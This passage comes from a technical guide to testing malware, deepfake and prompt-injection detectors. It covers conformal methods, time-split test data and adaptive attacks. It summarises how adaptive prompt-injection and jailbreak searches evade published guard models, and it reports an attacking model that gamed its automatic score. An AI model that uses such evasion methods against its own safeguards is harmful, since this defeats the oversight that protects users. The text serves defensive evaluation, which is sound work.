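A detector can also abstain when an input is unlike its training data. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested sixteen ways of measuring confidence or unfamiliarity on 30 months of Android apps. The 400 apps that the best method rated most doubtful each month contained 30.6% of that month's errors, compared with 11.7% for a random choice. When the detectors set aside about 400 apps a month, F1 on the remaining apps fell for nine of the sixteen methods. With one method, which measured how far an app was from typical examples, the detector misclassified 16.8% of the apps rated most familiar, twice the usual rate of about 8%.

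Those errors arose from natural change, but an attacker can cause worse ones deliberately. Abstention works best against attackers who don't know about it. In the MalSets experiment, one attacker kept modifying each app until the detector was confident that it was benign, and the same tactic defeats abstention. An attacker can also fill the review queue with strange but harmless files.

### Conformal p-values

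Conformal methods attach a guaranteed error rate to any measure of strangeness. The builder measures the strangeness of *n* held-out examples of a known kind and compares a new input with them:

*p* = (1 + number of examples at least as strange as the new input) / (*n* + 1)

If nine of 9,999 benign attachments are at least as strange as the new one, *p* is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If the scanner flags every attachment with a *p* of 0.1% or less, it will flag on average at most 0.1% of benign attachments, regardless of the model or the data.

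The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples and the new input is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled all 10,000 files and picked one to call new. The new file is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of being among the ten strangest is 10 in 10,000. The assumption is reasonable for benign mail over short periods, because people who send invoices don't choose them based on the scanner's scores. Berlin's fixed scale for false-positive rates relies on almost the same argument.

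A limit on false alarms does not limit misses. To limit misses, the builder could calibrate on malicious files and clear only attachments that are stranger than 95% of known malware. If new malicious files were exchangeable with the known ones, the scanner would wrongly clear at most 5% of them. But the attacker chooses a file after trying others, so it is not a random draw from past malware. If each new variant had an independent 5% chance of being cleared, an attacker who tried 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

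Researchers have extended the guarantee to some attacks. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that worst-case changes to an input break exchangeability, and that robust versions of conformal prediction restore the guarantee for a defined set of changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that covers noise up to a fixed size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recommends attacking the calibration examples too, so that they resemble what the attacker will send. These methods suit images better than malware, because malware authors can change as much of a file as they like. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can make the answer useless without breaking the guarantee, by forcing the method to list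 more possible labels. If a detector has only two labels, listing both is equivalent to abstaining.

Results are mixed in tests without an adaptive attacker. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) uses conformal methods to reject malware verdicts when the data have drifted. In the Android test by Herzog and colleagues, the four versions of this approach raised F1 on the accepted apps by 6 to 7 points, more than any other method. But they got worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones faster than the detectors they were built on did.

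Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use p-values to detect new attack methods. Their monitor compares each of the last ten attack prompts with every known method, and raises an alarm if no single method explains them for three steps in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen methods, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. With the monitors added, existing guard models escalated a larger share of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The theory assumes that prompts are independent draws from one method until the attacker switches to another. An attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the previous response breaks that assumption.

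### Recalibrating on recent attacks

Refitting the calibrator on recent attacks changes the probability attached to each score but not the order of the scores, so it can help only if the new attacks still score higher than most benign inputs. Biswas found one such case in a general language model with seven billion parameters, used as a detector. At its fixed threshold, the model missed 80.5% of hijacking instructions and flagged only 0.1% of ordinary documents. It scored a random hijacking attack above a random ordinary document 91% of the time, so a lower threshold would probably catch many more attacks.

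For ProtectAI-v2, the same comparison gave 42%, worse than guessing. When Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary documents, the detector's miss rate on hijacking rose from 69.3% to 99.3%, because the old threshold had caught attacks only by flagging 40% of everything. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 69.3% to 96.0%. Recalibration also helps little when the scores leave no room to move the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that reasons before answering gave 99.8% of inputs a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate when limited to a 1% false-positive rate.

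The calibration data also have to resemble the new attacks. When Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one collection and applied it to others, WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the error of another model, MD-Judge, on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Recent data are most useful when attacks change slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed jailbreaks that people shared online and found that a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, slowly enough to leave time for updates. But they assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector. After each update, an adaptive attacker can search again for attacks that the detector misses, and the defender has to find and label those attacks before recalibrating.

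Even immediate and perfect recalibration may not change the decision. If attackers disguise all 100 of the day's malicious attachments so that they fall among the 900,000 lowest-scoring files, the correct probability that a file in that group is malicious is about 0.01%. That is far below the 0.2% threshold, and blocking the group would stop about 900,000 legitimate files. The scanner would need a new signal to separate the 100 malicious files from the rest.

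## Building test data that resembles deployment

A detector can also fail without any attacker reacting to it, because its builder tested it on data unlike the inputs it receives in use. Suppose the builder of the mail scanner takes benign attachments from the company's archive and malware from a platform where security companies exchange samples. If the archive software adds a line to every file's header, the learning algorithm may use that line to separate the two classes. The scanner will do very well in the test, because the test files come from the same two sources, but badly on live mail, where malware and benign attachments arrive by the same route.

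A builder can guard against such mistakes in six steps:

1. Split the data by date, so that the detector trains on older files and the test uses newer ones.
2. Keep the share of malicious files in the test close to the real one.
3. Put near-identical files on the same side of the split.
4. Keep at least one whole source of data out of training, and test on it.
5. Check labels by hand, starting with the malicious files and the detector's apparent errors.
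6. Find out which features drive the verdicts and whether they have anything to do with malice.

### How often researchers get this wrong

Arp and colleagues checked for their ten pitfalls in 30 papers published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper, then resolved their disagreements with a third reviewer present. The table gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present.

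| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real inputs | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The reported figures hide errors that matter, such as false alarms | 33% |
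| Spurious correlations | The model learns something unrelated to the task | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the system with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The tests ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | The builder tunes settings or thresholds on the test data | 10% |
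| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the cases in their text. The reviewers chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages are rough. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the people who wrote the papers. The 49 who replied largely agreed with the diagnosis, and all of them accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

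One experiment measured the damage from sampling bias using AndroZoo, a public collection of Android apps from Google's store, several Chinese stores and other places. About 80% of the apps come from Google's store, but among those that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores this difference will end up with benign examples mostly from Google's store and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

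Arp and colleagues built a data set from 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store, the detection rate of the malware detector DREBIN fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict was the web address play.google.com, which shows that DREBIN had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

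*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for security research that uses or studies language models. The team defined nine pitfalls and reviewed all 72 relevant papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was failing to identify the exact model version, which was fully present in 73.6% of papers. When the team reran a published hate-speech detection method using three versions of GPT-4, it detected 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. A company that builds a guard model on a hosted language model therefore has to repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the version.

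Data leakage, the overlap of test data with training data, affected or probably affected 65% of the papers. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues trained a model to find flaws in software and added a fifth of the test examples to its training data. F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. However, in more than half of the affected or probably affected papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage and only suspected it, usually because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Such suspicions can be wrong. When Evertz and colleagues gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 functions from a well-known public collection, none of the models could complete any of them. That makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model can benefit from examples it can't reproduce.

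### Splitting by time

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose that 80 of the mail scanner's 100 daily malicious attachments belong to families it has trained on and 20 belong to new ones. It catches 99% of the first group and 54% of the second, which gives its usual detection rate of 90%. If the builder had pooled a year of attachments and split them at random into training and test sets, nearly every family would have appeared in both, and the measured detection rate would have been about 99%. The builder would have expected the scanner to miss about one malicious attachment a day, when it actually misses ten.

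In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three rules to prevent this kind of error. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, malicious and benign examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call. The share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android apps after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

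They applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. It gave DREBIN an F1 of 0.91. When they trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years, its F1 was 0.58. The F1 of a second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

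A single average hides how quickly a detector gets worse, so Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 for each month and summarise the curve as the area under time (AUT). If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the monthly values:

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

The AUT is the mean of the curve's average heights between neighbouring months, so a detector that stayed perfect would have an AUT of 1. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.6.

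A detector with a steady F1 of 0.6 can have the same AUT as one that starts at 0.9 and declines, but a company that retrains every month should prefer the second. In the Android test, a neural network had a higher AUT than DREBIN over 24 months (0.64 versus 0.58), although DREBIN was better for the first few months. The measurement window should therefore match the time between retrainings. The later version of the software, described in *TESSERACT* (2024), lets the tester choose a window such as the next three months.

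### Keeping the real class ratio

Changing the share of malware in the test set can distort F1 even more than ignoring dates. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware and tested it on later apps. The same trained detector had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. When 90% of the apps are malware, even a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, because there are few benign apps to cause false alarms. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

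Testing a mail scanner at the real ratio would require almost a million benign attachments for every 100 malicious ones. A builder with fewer benign attachments can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, then calculate precision from those rates and the real base rate. The training data can have a different ratio, as long as the builder corrects the detector's predicted probabilities for the difference.

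### Near-duplicates and whole sources

A criminal campaign may send hundreds of copies of one document with small changes. If some copies are in the training data and others are in the test data, the test partly measures memorization. *Gate AI* (2026), which describes how one vendor tests its prompt-injection detector, groups texts with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more. Jaccard similarity is the number of fragments two texts share divided by the number of distinct fragments across both. The vendor runs the test once with an ordinary random split and once with each group kept entirely in either the training or the test data. The difference between the scores shows how much near-duplicates raise the detector's score.

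Removing copies isn't enough if the remaining test data come from the same source as the training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows this with PIGuard, one of fifteen published prompt-injection detectors in the study. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None of the test attacks was among them, and including the attacks that PIGuard might have seen would have raised the figure only to 97.9%. But the seen and unseen attacks came from the same source and were planted in the same kinds of text.

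Liu then tested the detectors on the text they would screen in use, which tools such as a calendar or a banking service return to an AI agent. PIGuard caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% there but 15.2% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A detector's rank on one collection poorly predicted its rank on another.

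False alarms were more consistent between the two simulations, but testing on ordinary text did not predict them. ProtectAI-v2, which Biswas also found prone to false alarms on documents, flagged 1.2% of business emails and 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Since an agent's task usually involves several outputs, those alarms would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. The rates will differ in real use, but a company can run the same check on its own agents' harmless outputs without any attacks.

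The best detector in both simulations, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in one and 100% in the other. Liu searched the detector's main sources of agent-style training data and found no text from either test. The detector had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, so it may have done well because its training inputs had the right form. This explanation has not been well tested, because only two of the fifteen detectors had enough public information about their training for such a search.

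#### Leaving out one data set at a time

A builder who has several data sets can hold out each one in turn. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets, using linear probes that read a language model's activations. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when each data set was held out from training.

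The difference in pooled AUC looks small, but the results for each data set show what a user might experience. On one data set, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from that data set and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another, accuracy was 97.9% and 96.7%, respectively. The pooled AUC is also harder to interpret than the individual results because it combines scores from separately trained probes, and those scores may not share a scale.

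Much of the problem comes from how the data sets are built. Six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so anything that identified one of these data sets also revealed the label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The one-sided data sets account for only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on the mixed ones.

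Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the activations that identified the data set. The best improved results by 0.7 points and the worst reduced them by 1.75. Holding out sources therefore measures the problem but doesn't fix it. It can also understate the problem if the sources resemble one another more than they resemble live traffic.

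### Checking labels and looking for shortcuts

Wrong labels do most damage when attacks are rare. If labellers mark 0.01% of the mail scanner's benign attachments as malicious, they add 100 mislabelled files to the 100 real attacks. The scanner correctly passes nearly all of the mislabelled files, but the test counts these as misses, so the measured detection rate drops from 90% to about 45%. Since only 200 files are labelled malicious, the builder can check every one.

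Pendlebury and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and left out the roughly 13% in between. Arp and colleagues advise against dropping uncertain examples from the test, because they will occur in deployment and are probably the hardest to classify. A builder can keep them and report the results with and without them.

Shortcuts are harder to find than wrong labels because they raise the detector's score. Listing the most influential features can expose shortcuts, as it did with the store address in DREBIN. In *Taking the Red Pill*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues illustrate this check with a fictional company whose detector of software flaws turns out to rely on brackets and commas. Another good test is whether a detector can distinguish matched pairs, such as a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Evertz and colleagues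 cite research in which language models scored well at finding vulnerable functions but couldn't tell them from the fixed versions.

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) tests benchmark data rather than detectors. It fits a simple linear classifier to the output of a general-purpose model not trained to spot fakes. If that classifier scores well, a detector can do well on the benchmark without any forensic skill.

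Removing the shortcuts a builder finds may barely change a detector's performance. When Fomin removed 14 of them, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information. Collecting both classes from the same sources is a better remedy when possible.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Deepfake detection has some of the largest gaps between benchmark and field results. One reason, according to Help Net Security, is that many detectors look for traces that newer generators no longer leave. A face swap pastes a face onto a real frame and can leave a visible join, but a modern generator produces the whole frame, so it leaves no such join. Compression by video-call software and social networks can remove other traces.

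For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. Open-source detectors had a lower AUC on this data than on earlier benchmarks, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The best of them reached an AUC of 0.58. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy (*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, 2026).

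These figures apply to files of doubtful authenticity, because users often submitted files they couldn't judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues also left out items that their labellers couldn't classify. For some audio, they accepted a "fake" label only if two commercial detectors agreed with it, which favours detectors similar to those two. When the team leader relabelled a tenth of the data, the new labels differed from the originals for 6.6% to 9% of items, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label.

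A newer benchmark, *WildAIGC-Bench* (October 2026), covers only images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for fabricated pictures that had circulated online, many of them presented as evidence for a claim. Reviewers accepted a picture as fake only on specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph, and used no detector to select the images. The benchmark contains 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

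Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and compared them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs passed. Each of the ten purely visual detectors scored lower than it had averaged across eight older benchmarks. The one with the highest average fell from 95.0% to 60.6% because it caught only 23% of the fakes. AUC also fell for all ten, so moving the thresholds would not have solved the problem. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of all 24, at 79.2%, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging 1.6% of the photographs.

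At least three-quarters of the detectors missed 37% of the fakes. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. No detector both flagged the edited picture and passed the original. On 17 of the 20 such pairs of original and edited photographs, most detectors accepted both versions.

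Results for video are no better. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), seven conventional detectors had an average AUC of 0.51 on the original videos and 0.47 after simulated sharing on social media.

The general-purpose models' lead on images may partly reflect leakage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered some of the pictures before, and a model trained on a fact-check of a picture doesn't need to analyse the image. Models can also legitimately use background knowledge. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. Neither advantage would help much with a fake picture of something said to have happened yesterday.

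The general-purpose models also used text around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images to remove captions, watermarks and other surroundings, these models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points on average, while the visual detectors' rate rose by 5 points. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, the general-purpose models' rate fell by 45 points. Arp and colleagues point out that whether a correlation is a shortcut or a valid signal can depend on the detector's purpose. A generator's watermark is good evidence about a picture that somebody shared carelessly, but a forger can crop it out in seconds, so a builder who expects deliberate deception should rely on the detection rate for the cropped images.

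## Testing against attackers who adapt

Even test data with the right dates, sources and base rate contain only attacks created before the test began. Testing with static attacks, which are taken from such a fixed collection, therefore mainly shows whether the detector recognises known attacks. In the extreme case, a mail scanner that only matched file hashes could catch every file in a public malware collection and miss all new malware.

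Attacks made for one system often fail against another. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks on three language models and replayed them. The attacks worked again on the original target in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. A detector may therefore stop a public collection of attacks only because they were made for a different system.

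Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call testing with adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation. They warn that running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences.

### How image defences passed their own tests

Researchers learned much about testing against adaptive attackers from work on adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers who did not know the detector existed, attackers who knew its design but had no copy of it, and attackers who knew everything about it.

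One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra category for attacks. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack method at the whole classifier, including the extra category, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more. They also defeated the other nine detectors, although two made attacks considerably harder on simple images.

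A weak adaptive attack can overstate a detector's strength as much as a static one can. Another of the ten detectors ran the classifier about 30 times on each image, randomly switching off parts of the network, and flagged images on which the results varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They looked for the reason and found that the quantity they were trying to minimise varied too widely for their search to make progress. When they chose a better quantity, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

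### Blocking the search without removing the weakness

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, but a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight shades before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them with an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding.

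In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Some used steps like rounding, some added randomness that made the gradient point in a different direction each time, and others processed the image through so many steps that the gradient became vanishingly small or unusably large. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the inventors' limits on image changes. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated during training. The stronger of them still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack.

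If a detector's scores are nearly all 0 or 1, small changes to a malicious input may hardly move the score. A search guided by the score can then stall, even if a larger change would get the input past the detector.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such tests, and broke them all. In most cases they reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of a model without the defence.

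Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. The inventors often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some of their tests also optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have failed to fool the classifier. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing.

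Defences for images have improved only partly since then. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it works poorly for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change not used in training. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

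### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing with fixed lists of prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, an automated search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and a group of people. Each proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to choose the next attempt. The researchers picked the methods they expected to work best against each defence.

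The table shows how the automated search performed against seven of the defences, all protecting an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent worked in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, and the search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 attack tasks. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. The other four are detectors.

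| Defence | Static attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
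| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues emphasise that static attacks on the two prompting defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on a model specially trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely lowered the success rate of even the static attacks. The choice of model can also hide a defence's weakness. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so the test couldn't show whether any defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone and 47% to 81% of the time with a defence added.

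PIGuard was the hardest of the four detectors to evade, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it. In Liu's test at a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks. Much of its protection here may therefore come from a threshold that flags too many harmless texts.

The remaining defences did no better. Three trained the model on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks beat them in 96% to 100% of cases. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one of the three.

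The twelve defences don't include systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task.

### What human testers add

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants did not know which defences, if any, they faced, but they could watch the agent's actions after each attempt. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, and the search succeeded on 69% of them.

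The comparison favours the human participants, because many of them tried each combination, while the automated search ran only once on each. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one tester may therefore learn less than it would from a good automated attack, and much less than it would from many testers.

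Success rates per submission are hard to interpret when people choose how often to try. Against one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 in place and 9.3% succeeded without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted a working attack. For human testers, the number of tasks that at least one person solved and the time that took are more useful measures.

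Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell their human testers about every defence in the system. They also advise anyone who invents a defence to spend time attacking it by hand, since the inventor is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Jain and colleagues measured what attackers gain from repeated attempts. In each of 945 contests, one language model tried to make another break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the results of its earlier attempts, while the defending model started afresh each round. The defenders were general-purpose models rather than separate detectors, but a guard model that screens each input in isolation also starts afresh each time against attackers who can see how their earlier attempts went.

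| Defending model | Attacks that succeed in the first round | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attackers' success was still increasing in the fifteenth round, so the figures in the last column are not upper limits. Attackers improved partly because they could see their earlier attempts, not only because they had more of them. In a separate experiment on three tasks, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none.

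Test results also depend on the attacker. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though over three times as many contests. Even the combined results may understate the danger, because a language model may refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests for each model and task, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a secret in 30 contests and Gemini in three. When attackers used forged evidence of authority, Gemini failed in 26 contests and Claude in none. Telling the models in an added paragraph to trust the original task over later additions stopped all the attacks in two tasks involving false authority but didn't reduce the number of leaked secrets.

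### Detectors published with adaptive results

Some developers now publish tests of their own detectors against adaptive attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that judges each sentence by how well it fits the user's request and the surrounding text. With static attacks on AgentDojo, both this detector and PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. With adaptive attacks, the rate was 8.0% for the new detector and 26.7% for PIGuard, a difference that didn't appear in the static test. The agent completed 57.6% of its ordinary tasks with the new detector, 44.5% with PIGuard and 65.8% without a defence.

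The adaptive attack in this test was probably not very strong. Without any defence, it succeeded 52.5% of the time, while the static attack succeeded 59.6% of the time. An attacker who can adapt can also send the static attack, so the adaptive rate should have been at least as high. Nasr and colleagues also evaded PIGuard much more often, in 49% to 71% of cases depending on the model. The agents and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that a stronger attack might raise the 8.0%.

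Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, give an unusually complete account of how they tested a detector of adversarial images. They name each attack, state its number of steps and the maximum change it could make, repeat the training three times, and set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary images. When the attacks limited the change to each pixel, 51% to 57% of those that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, compared with at least 97% for simpler detectors. When the attacks limited the total change instead, 96% got past the new detector on one set of photographs, so it is an improvement only against certain changes.

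### Running the test

A builder can combine these lessons into seven steps:

1. Name each attack and its version, and state the attacker's access, the budget and what counts as success.
2. Attack the whole system, including the steps that prepare the input.
3. Fix the false-positive rate before the test and keep the threshold there.
4. Record success at several budgets and plot the results.
5. Repeat each attack with different random starting points.
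6. Check that a stronger attack never does worse than a weaker one.
7. Verify the successes by hand.

An attacker may need to beat only part of a complicated defence. Tramèr and colleagues often found that one or two components determined whether the whole defence failed. Testing those components separately helps in designing the attack, but the final result should come from attacking the complete system.

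Fixing the false-positive rate stops a builder from lowering a detector's threshold to make it look robust. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested needed a false-positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on colour photographs. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is too high for the mail scanner. Its builder should test at 0.1%, the rate the company plans to use.

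A plot of success against budget shows whether an attack had stopped improving before the test ended. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. The curve for Jain and colleagues' attackers was still rising when the test ended, so a longer test would probably have found more successes. Even a level curve doesn't prove that the defence is robust, since a different attack might continue to improve.

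Searches should be repeated because any one may succeed or fail by chance. Nasr and colleagues saw results vary widely between runs and expected several independent searches to do better than one. If a real attacker could repeat the search, the builder should count a file as evading detection when any run within the stated budget succeeds, and also report the average success rate for a single run.

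For the sixth step, Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is blocking the search:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Success stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the input without limit.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs where a gradient search finds none.
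- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.

If any of these signs appears, the tester should improve the attack before trusting the result. For malware, the third check needs adjusting, because the changed file must still work. A detector that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it doesn't cover every case.

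Automatic scoring can overcount or undercount successful attacks. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to score highly by exploiting language models' tendency to continue repeated text, so a high score was not evidence that the defence had failed. They therefore checked their reported successes by hand. Jain and colleagues' automatic checks could miss a secret that the model revealed while refusing a request, so a tester should also read a sample of the attacks scored as failures.

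### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose an attack on the mail scanner fails 300 times in a row. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 1%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes:

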